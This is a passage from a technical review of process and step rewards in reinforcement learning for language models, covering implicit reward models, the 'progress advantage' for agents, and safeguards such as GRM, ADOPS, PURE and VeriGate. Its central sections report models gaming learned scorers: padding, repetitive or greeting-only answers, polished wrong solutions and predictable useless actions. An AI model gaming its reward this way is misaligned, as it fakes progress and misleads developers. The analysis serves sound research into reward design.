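
Cui and colleagues attribute the frozen reward model's decline to over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model. The falling accuracy is consistent with that explanation, but the model's accuracy would also fall if the policy's solutions merely differed more from those it was trained on. Updating the reward model helps with either problem.

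Updating the reward model can also go wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related reward model for Llama-3.2-1B quickly dropped to chance accuracy when it was updated on whatever solutions the policy produced. The policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The updates failed because the data were imbalanced, with nearly all solutions to easy problems correct and nearly all solutions to hard ones wrong. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome for each problem stabilised the updates. PRIME probably gained similar protection by removing very easy and very hard problems.

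Gao, Chen and colleagues also object that PRIME's kind of training leaves the credit for individual steps "weakly identified", because the training labels only constrain the total for a solution. A total of +2 would fit the label equally well whether it came from one decisive step or from a few tokens of formatting. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes the poor generalisation of such models to their reliance on superficial cues in the wording. When such a model learns from pairs of solutions, each update raises the probability of the exact tokens in the better one, so an equally good solution in different words may benefit less.

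Gao, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, IPVRM, which trains the average log-ratio so far to predict the final outcome at every prefix. On Qwen3-8B, it chose among finished solutions about as well as the older kind of reward model (46.8% against 46.7%), but it was better at finding the first mistake in a solution, with an F1 score of 45.6 against 42.2. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the F1 scores were 39.1 and 25.4. Two reward models can therefore rank solutions equally well and still differ in how well they judge steps.

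Even the improved scores provide little information about single tokens. Gao, Chen and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens and had the model finish the solution once from each. The correlation between a token's reward and the outcome was 0.02. A low correlation was likely because a single token rarely decides the outcome, but the result doesn't support the idea that these rewards identify the decisive points in a solution.

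### Letting the policy score itself

A separate reward model may seem unnecessary if the policy itself is supposed to become the optimal model. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) drops the reward model and uses the log-ratio between the policy and its starting point. The method, SPRO, sums the log-ratios from the start of a solution to the current token, subtracts the average of this sum at the same position in other solutions to the problem, and adds the result to the usual outcome reward.

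SPRO's justification is that any language model is optimal for some reward, but that reward need not be the right one. The log-ratios of earlier tokens depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and leave only the current token's log-ratio. SPRO adds this log-ratio to the reward, whereas a drift penalty subtracts it. On average, adding it pushes the policy further from its starting point in whatever direction it has already moved. This could speed up learning while the outcome reward keeps the direction right, but it could also amplify a mistake.

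The results fit both possibilities. After 432 updates, SPRO averaged 36.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for PRIME and 32.3% for GRPO, and its solutions were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's. But when Wu, Liang and colleagues used the plain log-ratio as the reward, with PRIME's way of comparing solutions, accuracy fell from 35.6% at update 120 to 11.4% at update 160. When they used the running sum without the comparison at equal positions, accuracy rose to 38.4% over 400 updates, then fell to 11.1% twelve updates later. The full method was still stable at update 596.

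Gao, Chen and colleagues later compared these methods on four other models. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | SPRO | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.9 |

PRIME beat outcome training by less than one point on the Qwen models and did slightly worse than it on the Llama models. IPVRM did best throughout, but its own developers ran the tests, and its lead on the Llama models was tiny.

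### The progress advantage

Developers often release a model both before and after its final training, so anyone can compute the log-ratio of the two versions' probabilities. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls this log-ratio the *progress advantage* and uses it to judge agents that shop online, handle bookings or call other software.

In these tasks, the environment's replies can be random. The derivation still works, because the best policy at a prefix has the same form whatever happens next. Only the meaning of Q\* changes, since it now averages over the possible replies:

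$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s)$$

Suppose an agent calls a tool that works half the time, leaving it in a position worth 0.9 if the tool works and 0.1 if it fails. The call gets credit for the average, 0.5, in both cases, so the log-ratio depends on the decision to call the tool, not on whether the tool works. However, the sum of the log-ratios over an attempt no longer telescopes to the outcome minus a constant, because the outcome also depends on luck.

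Many current training methods have no drift penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that the clipping in PPO and its relatives has the same effect, because it keeps the ratio between new and old probabilities close to 1. But this ratio compares the policy with its previous version, not with the reference, so small changes can add up over hundreds of updates. A limit on drift also doesn't by itself give the policy the exponential form that the derivation requires. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of optimality is "barely falsifiable", since developers seldom publish how they trained their models.

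For most of the model families tested, the reference was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The log-ratio therefore includes the effects of all later training, such as fine-tuning on example conversations.

### Choosing among finished attempts

In their main test, Oh and colleagues had an agent attempt each task eight times and used the progress advantage to pick one attempt. The table compares the success rate (%) of these picks with that of random picks.

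| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemma4-4B: random | Gemma4-4B: progress advantage | Qwen3.5-9B: random | Qwen3.5-9B: progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (calling tools) | 200 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 100 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo (office and banking tasks) | 97 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 |
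| Average | | 33.1 | 38.8 | 54.7 | 62.1 |

The best of the trained reward models averaged 33.6% and 54.9%, barely better than chance. But the progress advantage only matched a single attempt with greedy decoding on BFCLv4, and did worse than a single greedy attempt on AgentDojo.

The headline figures are also biased upward. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules for combining the log-ratio's token scores into one score per attempt, and reported the best rule for each benchmark and model. On 50 tasks, the best of 25 useless rules could beat a random pick by several points by chance. When they used one rule for every setting, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of eight methods, although they chose that rule using the same results.

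How the log-ratios are combined matters partly because their average under the trained policy is the KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative, whereas an ordinary advantage averages to zero. A plain sum therefore tends to favour longer attempts, and Oh and colleagues often use an average or an extreme value instead.

### Predicting success and finding mistakes

A second test measured how well the progress advantage separates successful attempts from failed ones, using AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the airline tasks, the progress advantage averaged 0.78 over four models, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On similar retail tasks, it scored between 0.66 and 0.72, while the judge reached 0.85 or more for three of the four models. With one fixed combination for all settings, the judge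 ranked first overall.

These estimates are rough. Qwen3-14B succeeded on only 12% of the 50 airline tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.44 to 0.96. A fairer test allowed the same choice of 25 combinations when using either model's probabilities alone. The ratio averaged 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the trained model alone and 0.70 for the reference alone. Comparing the two models seems to help, but either one alone already provides much of the signal.

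Oh and colleagues also picked the lowest-scoring step to try to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents. On one of the two groups of attempts, this was almost as accurate as a model trained to find such mistakes. The attempts came from GPT-4o, so the score can carry over to text by another model.

The clearest test of the theory is a small experiment in which the true reference was known. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on two puzzle games, and the log-ratio was then used to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves are deterministic, the log-ratio with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. When the base model replaced the true reference, the log-ratio beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended 80% of the time, both references helped about equally and fell far short of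 a perfect choice. The derivation can therefore work very well under the right conditions, but most released models come without the reference it needs.

### Ranking is an easier test than training

In their experiments, Oh and colleagues use the progress advantage only to score finished attempts, never to train a policy. For one variant, they further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, rewarding task success rather than the progress advantage. They then used the new log-ratio to choose among the original model's attempts, which raised the success rate from 35% to 38%.

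Choosing among eight ordinary attempts only requires the score to be accurate on the kinds of text the agent already writes, while training pushes the agent towards whatever text scores highest. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* shows that ranking can work even when the score departs from the theory behind it. Its reward models ranked solutions just as well without the reference model, although the theory depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

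The progress advantage is vulnerable under such pressure because a log-ratio has no upper limit. If the base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in ten, that token scores 11.5 before scaling by β. Special formatting and tool-call syntax could easily produce ratios of this size. In one example from Oh and colleagues, tool-call text receives positive scores, appropriately, because the calls were correct. But a policy trained on the score might learn to make unnecessary calls. No one has reported this, but one of the simpler versions of SPRO trained well for 400 updates before it collapsed, so a reward based on the log-ratio can look reliable for a long time before it fails.

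*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes the training method for agents that is closest to the progress advantage. It trains a separate reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the better attempt gets the higher total. Each step's reward is the log-ratio between the reward model and the policy that generated the latest attempts, so the scores change as the policy does. The progress advantage comes from a fixed pair of models, so a policy trained on it would have a frozen scorer, which did worse in PRIME's experiments.

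## How can a reward for progress still be gamed?

Under an exact progress reward, padding earns nothing, because a model later loses whatever reward it gains from a useless step. A model can still game the reward if the trainer's formula lets it keep part of that gain, or if the formula is exact but the scorer rates a bad solution highly.

### Gains that the model never pays back

Some trainers reward gains in the probability of success but reduce or drop the penalty for losses. One reason to do this is that Liang and colleagues found that full penalties could teach a model to stop searching. But suppose the model miscounts in the counting problem, lowering its success probability from 0.50 to 0.30, and then corrects the mistake, raising it back to 0.50. The exact rewards for these two steps are −0.20 and +0.20. If the trainer replaces the negative reward with zero, the model receives 0.20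 each time it repeats the detour. Ten detours give it 2.00, twice the reward for a correct answer.

If a step's weight includes later rewards, training can teach a model to make deliberate mistakes and then correct them, because each mistake gets credit for the correction. If each step is weighted only by its own reward, training would not teach this trick, since the mistake gets zero and only the correction becomes more likely.

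A reward for gains alone can be gamed even if the model doesn't make mistakes on purpose. Suppose a risky step is equally likely to raise the success probability from 0.50 to 0.70 or lower it to 0.30. The step makes no progress on average, but the reward gives it 0.10 on average. Noise in the estimates has the same effect, because the reward counts estimated gains and ignores estimated losses. With eight sampled continuations before and after a step, a restatement at a success probability of 0.50 earns about 0.10 on average, so ten restatements would earn about as much as a correct answer.

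A reward for progress can encourage stalling if it leaves out the discount used in training. Suppose the trainer rewards each step by the plain change in potential but discounts later rewards by 5% per step. The model has made its plan, which has a potential of 0.50, and can't finish the problem. If it gives a wrong answer now, the potential falls to zero and the model receives a penalty of 0.50. If it first writes 20 restatements, which leave the potential unchanged, the penalty is discounted to 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, of its original size, so stalling reduces it by 0.32. The correct shaping reward, 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s), subtracts 0.025 for each restatement, and the discounted sum of those deductions exactly cancels the 0.32 gained by stalling.

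This mismatch should be rare in practice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that trainers commonly set the discount to 1 for language models because every response has a finite length. *CIGPO* also uses no discounted returns across turns.

### Stopping at a promising point

A more common mistake is failing to reset the potential to zero when the solution ends. As in the earlier cut-off example, a model that stops after the fourth step of the counting problem, when the potential is 0.90, keeps a total reward of 0.70. If it answers instead, and the last step's reward depends on the true outcome, it receives a total of 0.80 for a correct answer and −0.20 for a wrong one. If the true probability of success is 0.90, answering also earns 0.70 on average, so the model gains nothing by stopping.

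That balance disappears if the scorer overestimates the chance of success. If the true chance is only 0.60, answering earns 0.40 on average, while stopping still earns 0.70. Adding a separate reward of 1 for a correct answer raises the average for answering to 1.00. But if the trainer multiplies the progress reward by α, answering earns 0.60 + 0.40α on average and stopping earns 0.70α, so stopping earns more once α exceeds 2.

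A response can also end by reaching the length limit. If the trainer subtracts the potential only after a stop token, a model that has reached a potential of 0.90 and is about to answer wrongly gets −0.20 if it answers and +0.70 if it rambles until the limit.

The rewards for some search agents have a milder version of this fault by design. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards each turn except the last for the change in the probability of the known answer, and rewards the last turn only for the outcome. The scheme never subtracts the accumulated gain, so if the evidence raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.80 and the model then answers wrongly, the model keeps the 0.75 reward from the earlier turns.

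Before any rescaling, a correct attempt still earns more than a wrong one, because the amount kept is always below 1. But the model can earn a higher average reward by searching in a way that succeeds less often. Suppose one way of searching raises the probability of the known answer from 0.05 to 0.30 and leads to a correct response 50% of the time. Another raises it from 0.05 to 0.60 but leads to a correct response 40% of the time. The average total reward is 0.75 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

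### Small leftovers and group normalisation

Giving the progress reward a small weight may not limit the harm from these faults when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a problem are all wrong, and an imperfect shaping reward leaves them with totals of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the trainer makes the shaping reward a hundred times smaller, these advantages stay the same. By comparison, a single correct answer among four gets +1.73 when the outcome is the only reward.

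With exact shaping, all four wrong answers would have the same total reward, so normalisation would have no difference to magnify. But this holds only if the trainer normalises the totals. Some trainers instead pool the rewards of individual steps, which differ even when the totals are equal.

The clearest documented collapse under a difference reward came from this combination. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. With Φ<sub>t</sub> for that score, the extra reward was

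$$r_t=0.1\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}).$$

The differences telescope, so over a whole attempt they could add or subtract at most 0.1, while completing the task earned 10. Yet the agents learned to predict perfectly and completed almost no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

The trainer pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts at the same task. When all four failed, the steps differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the standard deviation magnified those differences, and the largest weights reached about 7 to 9. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed these weights.

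Telescoping gave no protection because each step's weight depended only on that step's own reward. An accurate prediction raised the reward for the current step, and the matching deduction applied to the next. Training therefore favoured actions with predictable results. As the agent succeeded less often, more groups failed completely, which gave the prediction reward even more influence. By the end, the predictions were always right, so their score no longer changed and the reward was zero. With no successes left to learn from, the agent did not recover even when Wang turned off the division.

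The table shows the share of 140 test tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model completed after training.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with task reward only | 42.9 |
| With prediction reward | 0.7 |
| With prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 52.9 |
| Task reward only, no division by standard deviation | 57.9 |

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit. Training collapsed in eleven runs that kept both the reward and the division, across three model sizes and several group sizes. It also collapsed in an online-shopping environment, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0%. PPO, which doesn't use this division, did not collapse with the same reward.

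Wang also tested random rewards of similar variance that the agent could not influence. Success during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the agent did not get stuck. Magnified noise can therefore greatly reduce success, but a complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can control.

The potential in these experiments was the accuracy of the agent's predictions, which need not be related to completing the task. If the potential had been a good estimate of the success probability, magnifying it in failed groups might have helped. IGPO, the search-agent method described earlier, also rescales its information gains within each group, and its developers reported no collapse. Wang's result is therefore strong evidence against this way of delivering a reward, but weaker evidence against rewarding progress towards a correct answer.

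### When a model judges the ending

Even correctly summed score differences can reward a wrong solution more than a correct one if no program checks the final answer. The rewards then telescope to c<sub>K</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>, the scorer's rating after the last step minus its rating of the bare problem. Since c<sub>0</sub> is the same for every solution to a problem, only the last score affects how the solutions rank. Suppose the scorer gives the bare counting problem 0.20, a terse correct solution 0.85 and a polished wrong one 0.95. The correct solution earns 0.65 and the wrong one earns 0.75. If the true outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) replaced the last score, they would earn 0.80 and −0.20.

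A scorer is likely to make such errors during training because the model keeps producing text unlike the scorer's training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-token texts, so the scorer must extrapolate.

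*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such scores are the only reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. Their summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines results from two runs that optimised different rewards.

In one run, the reward was the last score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a process reward model trained to estimate the probability of success. Summed progress rewards would give the same signal, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes c<sub>0</sub>. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The model wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

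To find out how much of the increase came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest without changing the mathematics. On average, the original model's solutions scored 0.246, the trained model's scored 0.641, and the reworded versions scored 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain. In a separate test with a larger Skywork scorer, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, so the trained model had probably learned phrases that raised the score.

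Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content. But accuracy on the training problems barely changed, so the content may have looked more like a good solution even if the reasoning was no better.

The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step, and rewarded each solution for its lowest step score. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model's entire response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no error. The run did not use a progress reward, but one would not have helped, because the lowest score in a one-step response is also the last score.

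The problems in the Skywork run were so hard for the model that its accuracy, at 3 to 4%, had little room to fall. The run shows that a learned reward can rise greatly without better reasoning, but it doesn't show how much damage the same reward would do to a model that could solve the problems.

Adding a reward for correct answers would not necessarily have fixed this either. When every attempt in a group fails, all receive the same outcome reward, so the learned score alone determines which attempts training reinforces. GRPO then rescales the differences in that score, so even small ones can affect training as much as large ones. Checking outcomes therefore gives the least protection against a bad scorer on hard problems, where developers most want a progress reward.

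In another case, Rahman and colleagues found that their model learned to append a second problem to its response. The scorer evaluated that problem instead of the original and gave a perfect score of 1.0, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### True sentences that lead nowhere

A scorer can also judge every step correctly and still reward useless ones if it measures something other than progress. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, models learned to write true but uninformative sentences about a text. If the final answer was correct, each sentence faithful to the text earned +1 and each unfaithful one earned −1, so a sentence that repeated an obvious fact earned as much as the one that settled the question.

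The remedy was an *information gain penalty*. For each faithful sentence, the trainer finds the most similar earlier sentence using an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the trainer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each repetition of that earlier sentence so far, including this one. The first repetition earns 0.8, the next three earn 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and later ones earn nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated sequences of words.

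Despite its name, the information gain penalty measures similarity between sentences, not progress towards the answer. A sentence about an irrelevant detail can earn the full +1 if it is unlike anything before it. Even close repetition increases the reward at first, since four repetitions of one sentence add 2.0.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the information gain penalty lowered answer accuracy, measured by word overlap, from 62.3 to 61.1, and removing the penalty on repeated word sequences lowered it to 54.7. Literal repetition therefore seems to have been the larger problem. The drop to 61.1 is less certain because scores varied by about 0.7 between runs.

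### Is the short record a sign of safety?

Most documented cases of gaming involve rewards for the level of a score, often added up or averaged over many steps. For example, Gao and colleagues found empty steps when they added up raw scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate rewards for desirable behaviour whether or not its answer was correct. By update 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell.

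The same pattern appears when models are trained to evaluate answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, as its process reward rose and its outcome reward fell.

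Fewer cases involve rewards computed as differences, and some of those rewards are differences only in form. *InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that help users with tasks such as troubleshooting a phone. It rewards the agent for asking a question based on how much the user's reply changes the log-probability of the agent's next action. Because the next action is different each time, the terms don't cancel across turns. In theory, the average reward for a turn is never negative, so a longer conversation can earn more.

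To prevent this, the trainer reduces the information reward when the agent's attempts differ clearly in task success. Without this adjustment, generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?" made up 31.2% of the most highly rewarded turns, up from 12.4%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5. Generic questions also earned a higher mean reward (0.27) than specific requests for missing information (0.24).

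This looks like partial gaming, but the evidence is not strong. The adjustment multiplies the information reward by at most one half, so removing it probably also at least doubled the reward's weight. The effect on task success is also unclear. In the travel-planning results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the adjustment scores exactly 0.004 below a competing method on all eight groups of tasks, and separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a constant gap.

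The table sorts the failures by the evidence for them.

| Failure | Reward | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and repetition | Level of a step score, summed or averaged | Many runs, with different tasks and scorers |
| Convincing but wrong solutions | Last learned score, equivalent to summed differences | One run by Tiwari and colleagues |
| Predictable but useless actions | Change in prediction accuracy, divided by the group's standard deviation | Eleven collapses reported by Wang |
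| Generic questions | Information gain that does not telescope | One comparison in *InfoPO* |
| Avoiding searches | Information gain compared with random documents | Reported by Liang and colleagues |
| Deliberate detours, stalling or stopping early | Differences that the model does not fully pay back | None found; the formulas allow it |
| Early guesses or splitting one insight into several steps | Change in the likelihood of the known answer | None found; some formulas allow it |

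Part of the contrast exists because rewarding the change in a score has a real advantage over rewarding its level. Gao et al. and Setlur et al. each saw training degenerate when they rewarded the level, but not when they rewarded the change. These comparisons are much better evidence than a count of published failures, because the form of the reward was the main thing that differed.

But rewarding differences mainly protects against padding, not against a scorer that overrates the ending or a trainer that magnifies small differences. In Wang's experiments, two rewards based on a score's level rather than its change avoided the collapse caused by the prediction-based difference reward. One rewarded the agent's stated confidence and the other rewarded accurate recall. The comparison is not clean because they measured different things from the prediction reward, but it does show that rewarding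 differences is not always safer.

The small number of reports of the other failures probably has more to do with a lack of testing. Researchers usually combine difference rewards with a checked outcome, which hides some of the scorer's errors. Many runs are also short. The main TIPS experiment lasted 500 updates, and one version of SPRO collapsed only after 400. Most studies report accuracy and length without classifying what the model wrote, so they could miss mild gaming that leaves accuracy unchanged.

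A direct test would train a capable model for thousands of updates on a learned score alone, once with summed levels and once with summed differences. The closest existing experiment to the summed-differences version is Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run, in which the reward rose about eightfold with almost no change in accuracy.

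## Which safeguards against gaming work, and what do they cost?

Every safeguard against gaming limits how a step reward can influence training. The strictest ones prevent the model from gaining anything from a high step score, but the model then learns little from the score. With looser ones, the model can learn more, but it may also learn the scorer's mistakes.

### Cancelling the step reward over a whole solution

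Forbes and colleagues adapted two methods from classical reinforcement learning to process reward models. One of them, *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), subtracts a solution's average step reward from the reward for each of its steps:

$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F$$

The adjusted rewards sum to zero in every solution, so each solution's total reward is just its outcome reward. If a scorer gives +1 to a good step and −1 to a bad one, the five steps of the counting problem score +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1, with an average of 0.6. GRM subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.4, +0.4, −1.6, +0.4 and +0.4.

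The scorer no longer has any effect if the trainer compares whole solutions by their total reward, as GRPO normally does. It matters only if the trainer weights each step by its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step on. With an outcome reward of 1, the five steps have returns-to-go of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.4. The miscount has the lowest and its correction the highest, as a developer would want.

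But these weights bring back an incentive to pad. Suppose the model has written the first four steps and is ready to give the correct answer. Its return-to-go is 1.4 if it answers now and about 2.5 if it first restates the range ten times, although the total is 1 in both cases. The restatements raise the average, but much of the extra deduction falls on earlier steps, which policy-gradient methods leave out of the return-to-go. Delta had the same flaw. The guarantee covers only which solution earns the most in total, so individual updates can still favor padding.

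The other method, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), changes the step rewards only when they could affect which solution is best. Let U be the scorer's total reward from the present step to the end. Let U\* be the total that an optimal policy would collect from the same prefix, or zero if that is negative. ADOPS adds this correction to the step's reward, where ε is a small positive number:

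$$F_2=\begin{cases}\min(0,\;1+U^*-U-\epsilon) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ \max(0,\;U^*-U) & \text{if the answer is correct}\end{cases}$$

Suppose U\* is 3, the scorer's total for the five-step solution above. A wrong solution padded with twenty restatements might score 20. The correction at its first step cuts this to just under 4, which is less than a correct solution gets, since that earns at least 3 from the scorer plus 1 for its answer. Wrong solutions already below that limit keep their rewards, so one failed attempt can still earn more than another. The trainer has to estimate U\*, because nobody knows the optimal policy.

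Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each step had a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they found the solution with the highest combined reward for its steps and answer. The table shows the share of all stored solutions in each category.

| Reward | Correct and top (%) | Correct, not top (%) | Wrong and top (%) | Wrong, not top (%) |
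|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw step labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

Raw labels ranked most correct solutions below the top because longer solutions could collect more reward. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from their formulas, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about training. The experiment measured which stored solutions each reward favours, without training a model on the rewards to see what it would write.

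Delta's 13.5% probably overstates its danger. Its step rewards sum to the label of the first step, so with an outcome reward of 1, a wrong solution normally beats a correct one only if the correct one began with a bad step. Only 0.6% of the solutions were correct and not top, so many of the wrong solutions at the top probably belong to questions with no correct solution in the dataset. None of these solutions counted as top under GRM, because it gives every solution to such a question a total of zero and the test counted only positive totals.

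### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues keep the scorer's influence but change how its scores combine. In their method, PURE, a low score counts against the worst step and everything before it. If w is the position of the worst step in a solution of n steps, the return at step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

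To get nearly this result from ordinary training code, they multiply each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i,\qquad T=0.1$$

Adding a step that scores above the worst one doesn't change the return, so padding gains nothing. But this method assigns credit more crudely. If the steps of the counting problem scored 0.8, 0.7, −0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the first three would each have a return of −0.9 and the last two a return of zero. The good plan would get as much blame as the miscount, and the correction would get no credit.

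Training on summed scores had collapsed by update 25, but the worst-step version stayed stable past update 200. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows results from training that used the scorer on all 8,000 problems and checked the answers to only 800 of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Scorer only | Checked answers only | Scorer, with a tenth of answers checked |
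|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report a scorer-only result of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their five benchmark scores average 48.3. The same model's rise to 53.3 comes almost entirely from one 40-problem contest, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. The other two models' gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points over checked answers alone are more convincing. Training with the scorer also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

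These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. In every scorer-only run, the model eventually learned to game the reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at update 270, when the scorer's reward rose and accuracy fell sharply.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of gaming. In the first, already seen with summed scores, the model wrote about a problem without solving it. In the second, which appeared with an unsuitable baseline, the model put its whole solution into one very long step, as Rahman and colleagues' model did. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps fixed this. In the third, which ended the scorer-only runs, the model wrote nothing or answered with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday."

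An answer that gives a greeting but no solution contains no mistake to penalise, as in Tiwari and colleagues' run with a worst-step reward. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its rating of the greeting can't reflect the missing solution. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, checking a tenth of the answers prevented this kind of gaming.

Even checking answers did not always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365. A few long, highly repetitive responses had passed the answer check, and within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. A filter that gave repetitive responses no reward didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the filter missed.

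In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also trace gaming to the summing of step rewards, which either lengthens solutions or cuts exploration short, depending on the rewards' sign. Their method divides the sum by length, merges neighbouring steps with similar values, and rescales the rewards for process, outcome and format separately. They report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics and in questions that combine several facts. Dividing by length doesn't prevent all gaming, since repeating a high-scoring step can raise the average, as Gao and colleagues showed.

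### Consulting the scorer only when every answer fails

A trainer who can check answers may not need the scorer on most problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the scorer only when every attempt fails, because GRPO then gets no training signal from the outcome. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

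The table shows the 1.5B model's average accuracy over the six benchmarks. "Product of scores" means multiplying a solution's step scores into a single reward.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Checked answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of scores, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product of scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, on every problem | 21.7 |
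| VeriGate's step rewards, only when all attempts fail | 27.8 |

Restricting the scorer to failed groups affected accuracy far more than the choice of step reward did. The restriction raised accuracy by 16.7 points with the product and by 6.1 points with VeriGate's own rewards. With it in place, accuracy differed by about one point between the two rewards.

Agrawal and colleagues report gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model. These are averages of relative gains and correspond to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single contest. A corrected version of GRPO that uses no step scores reached 26.6%.

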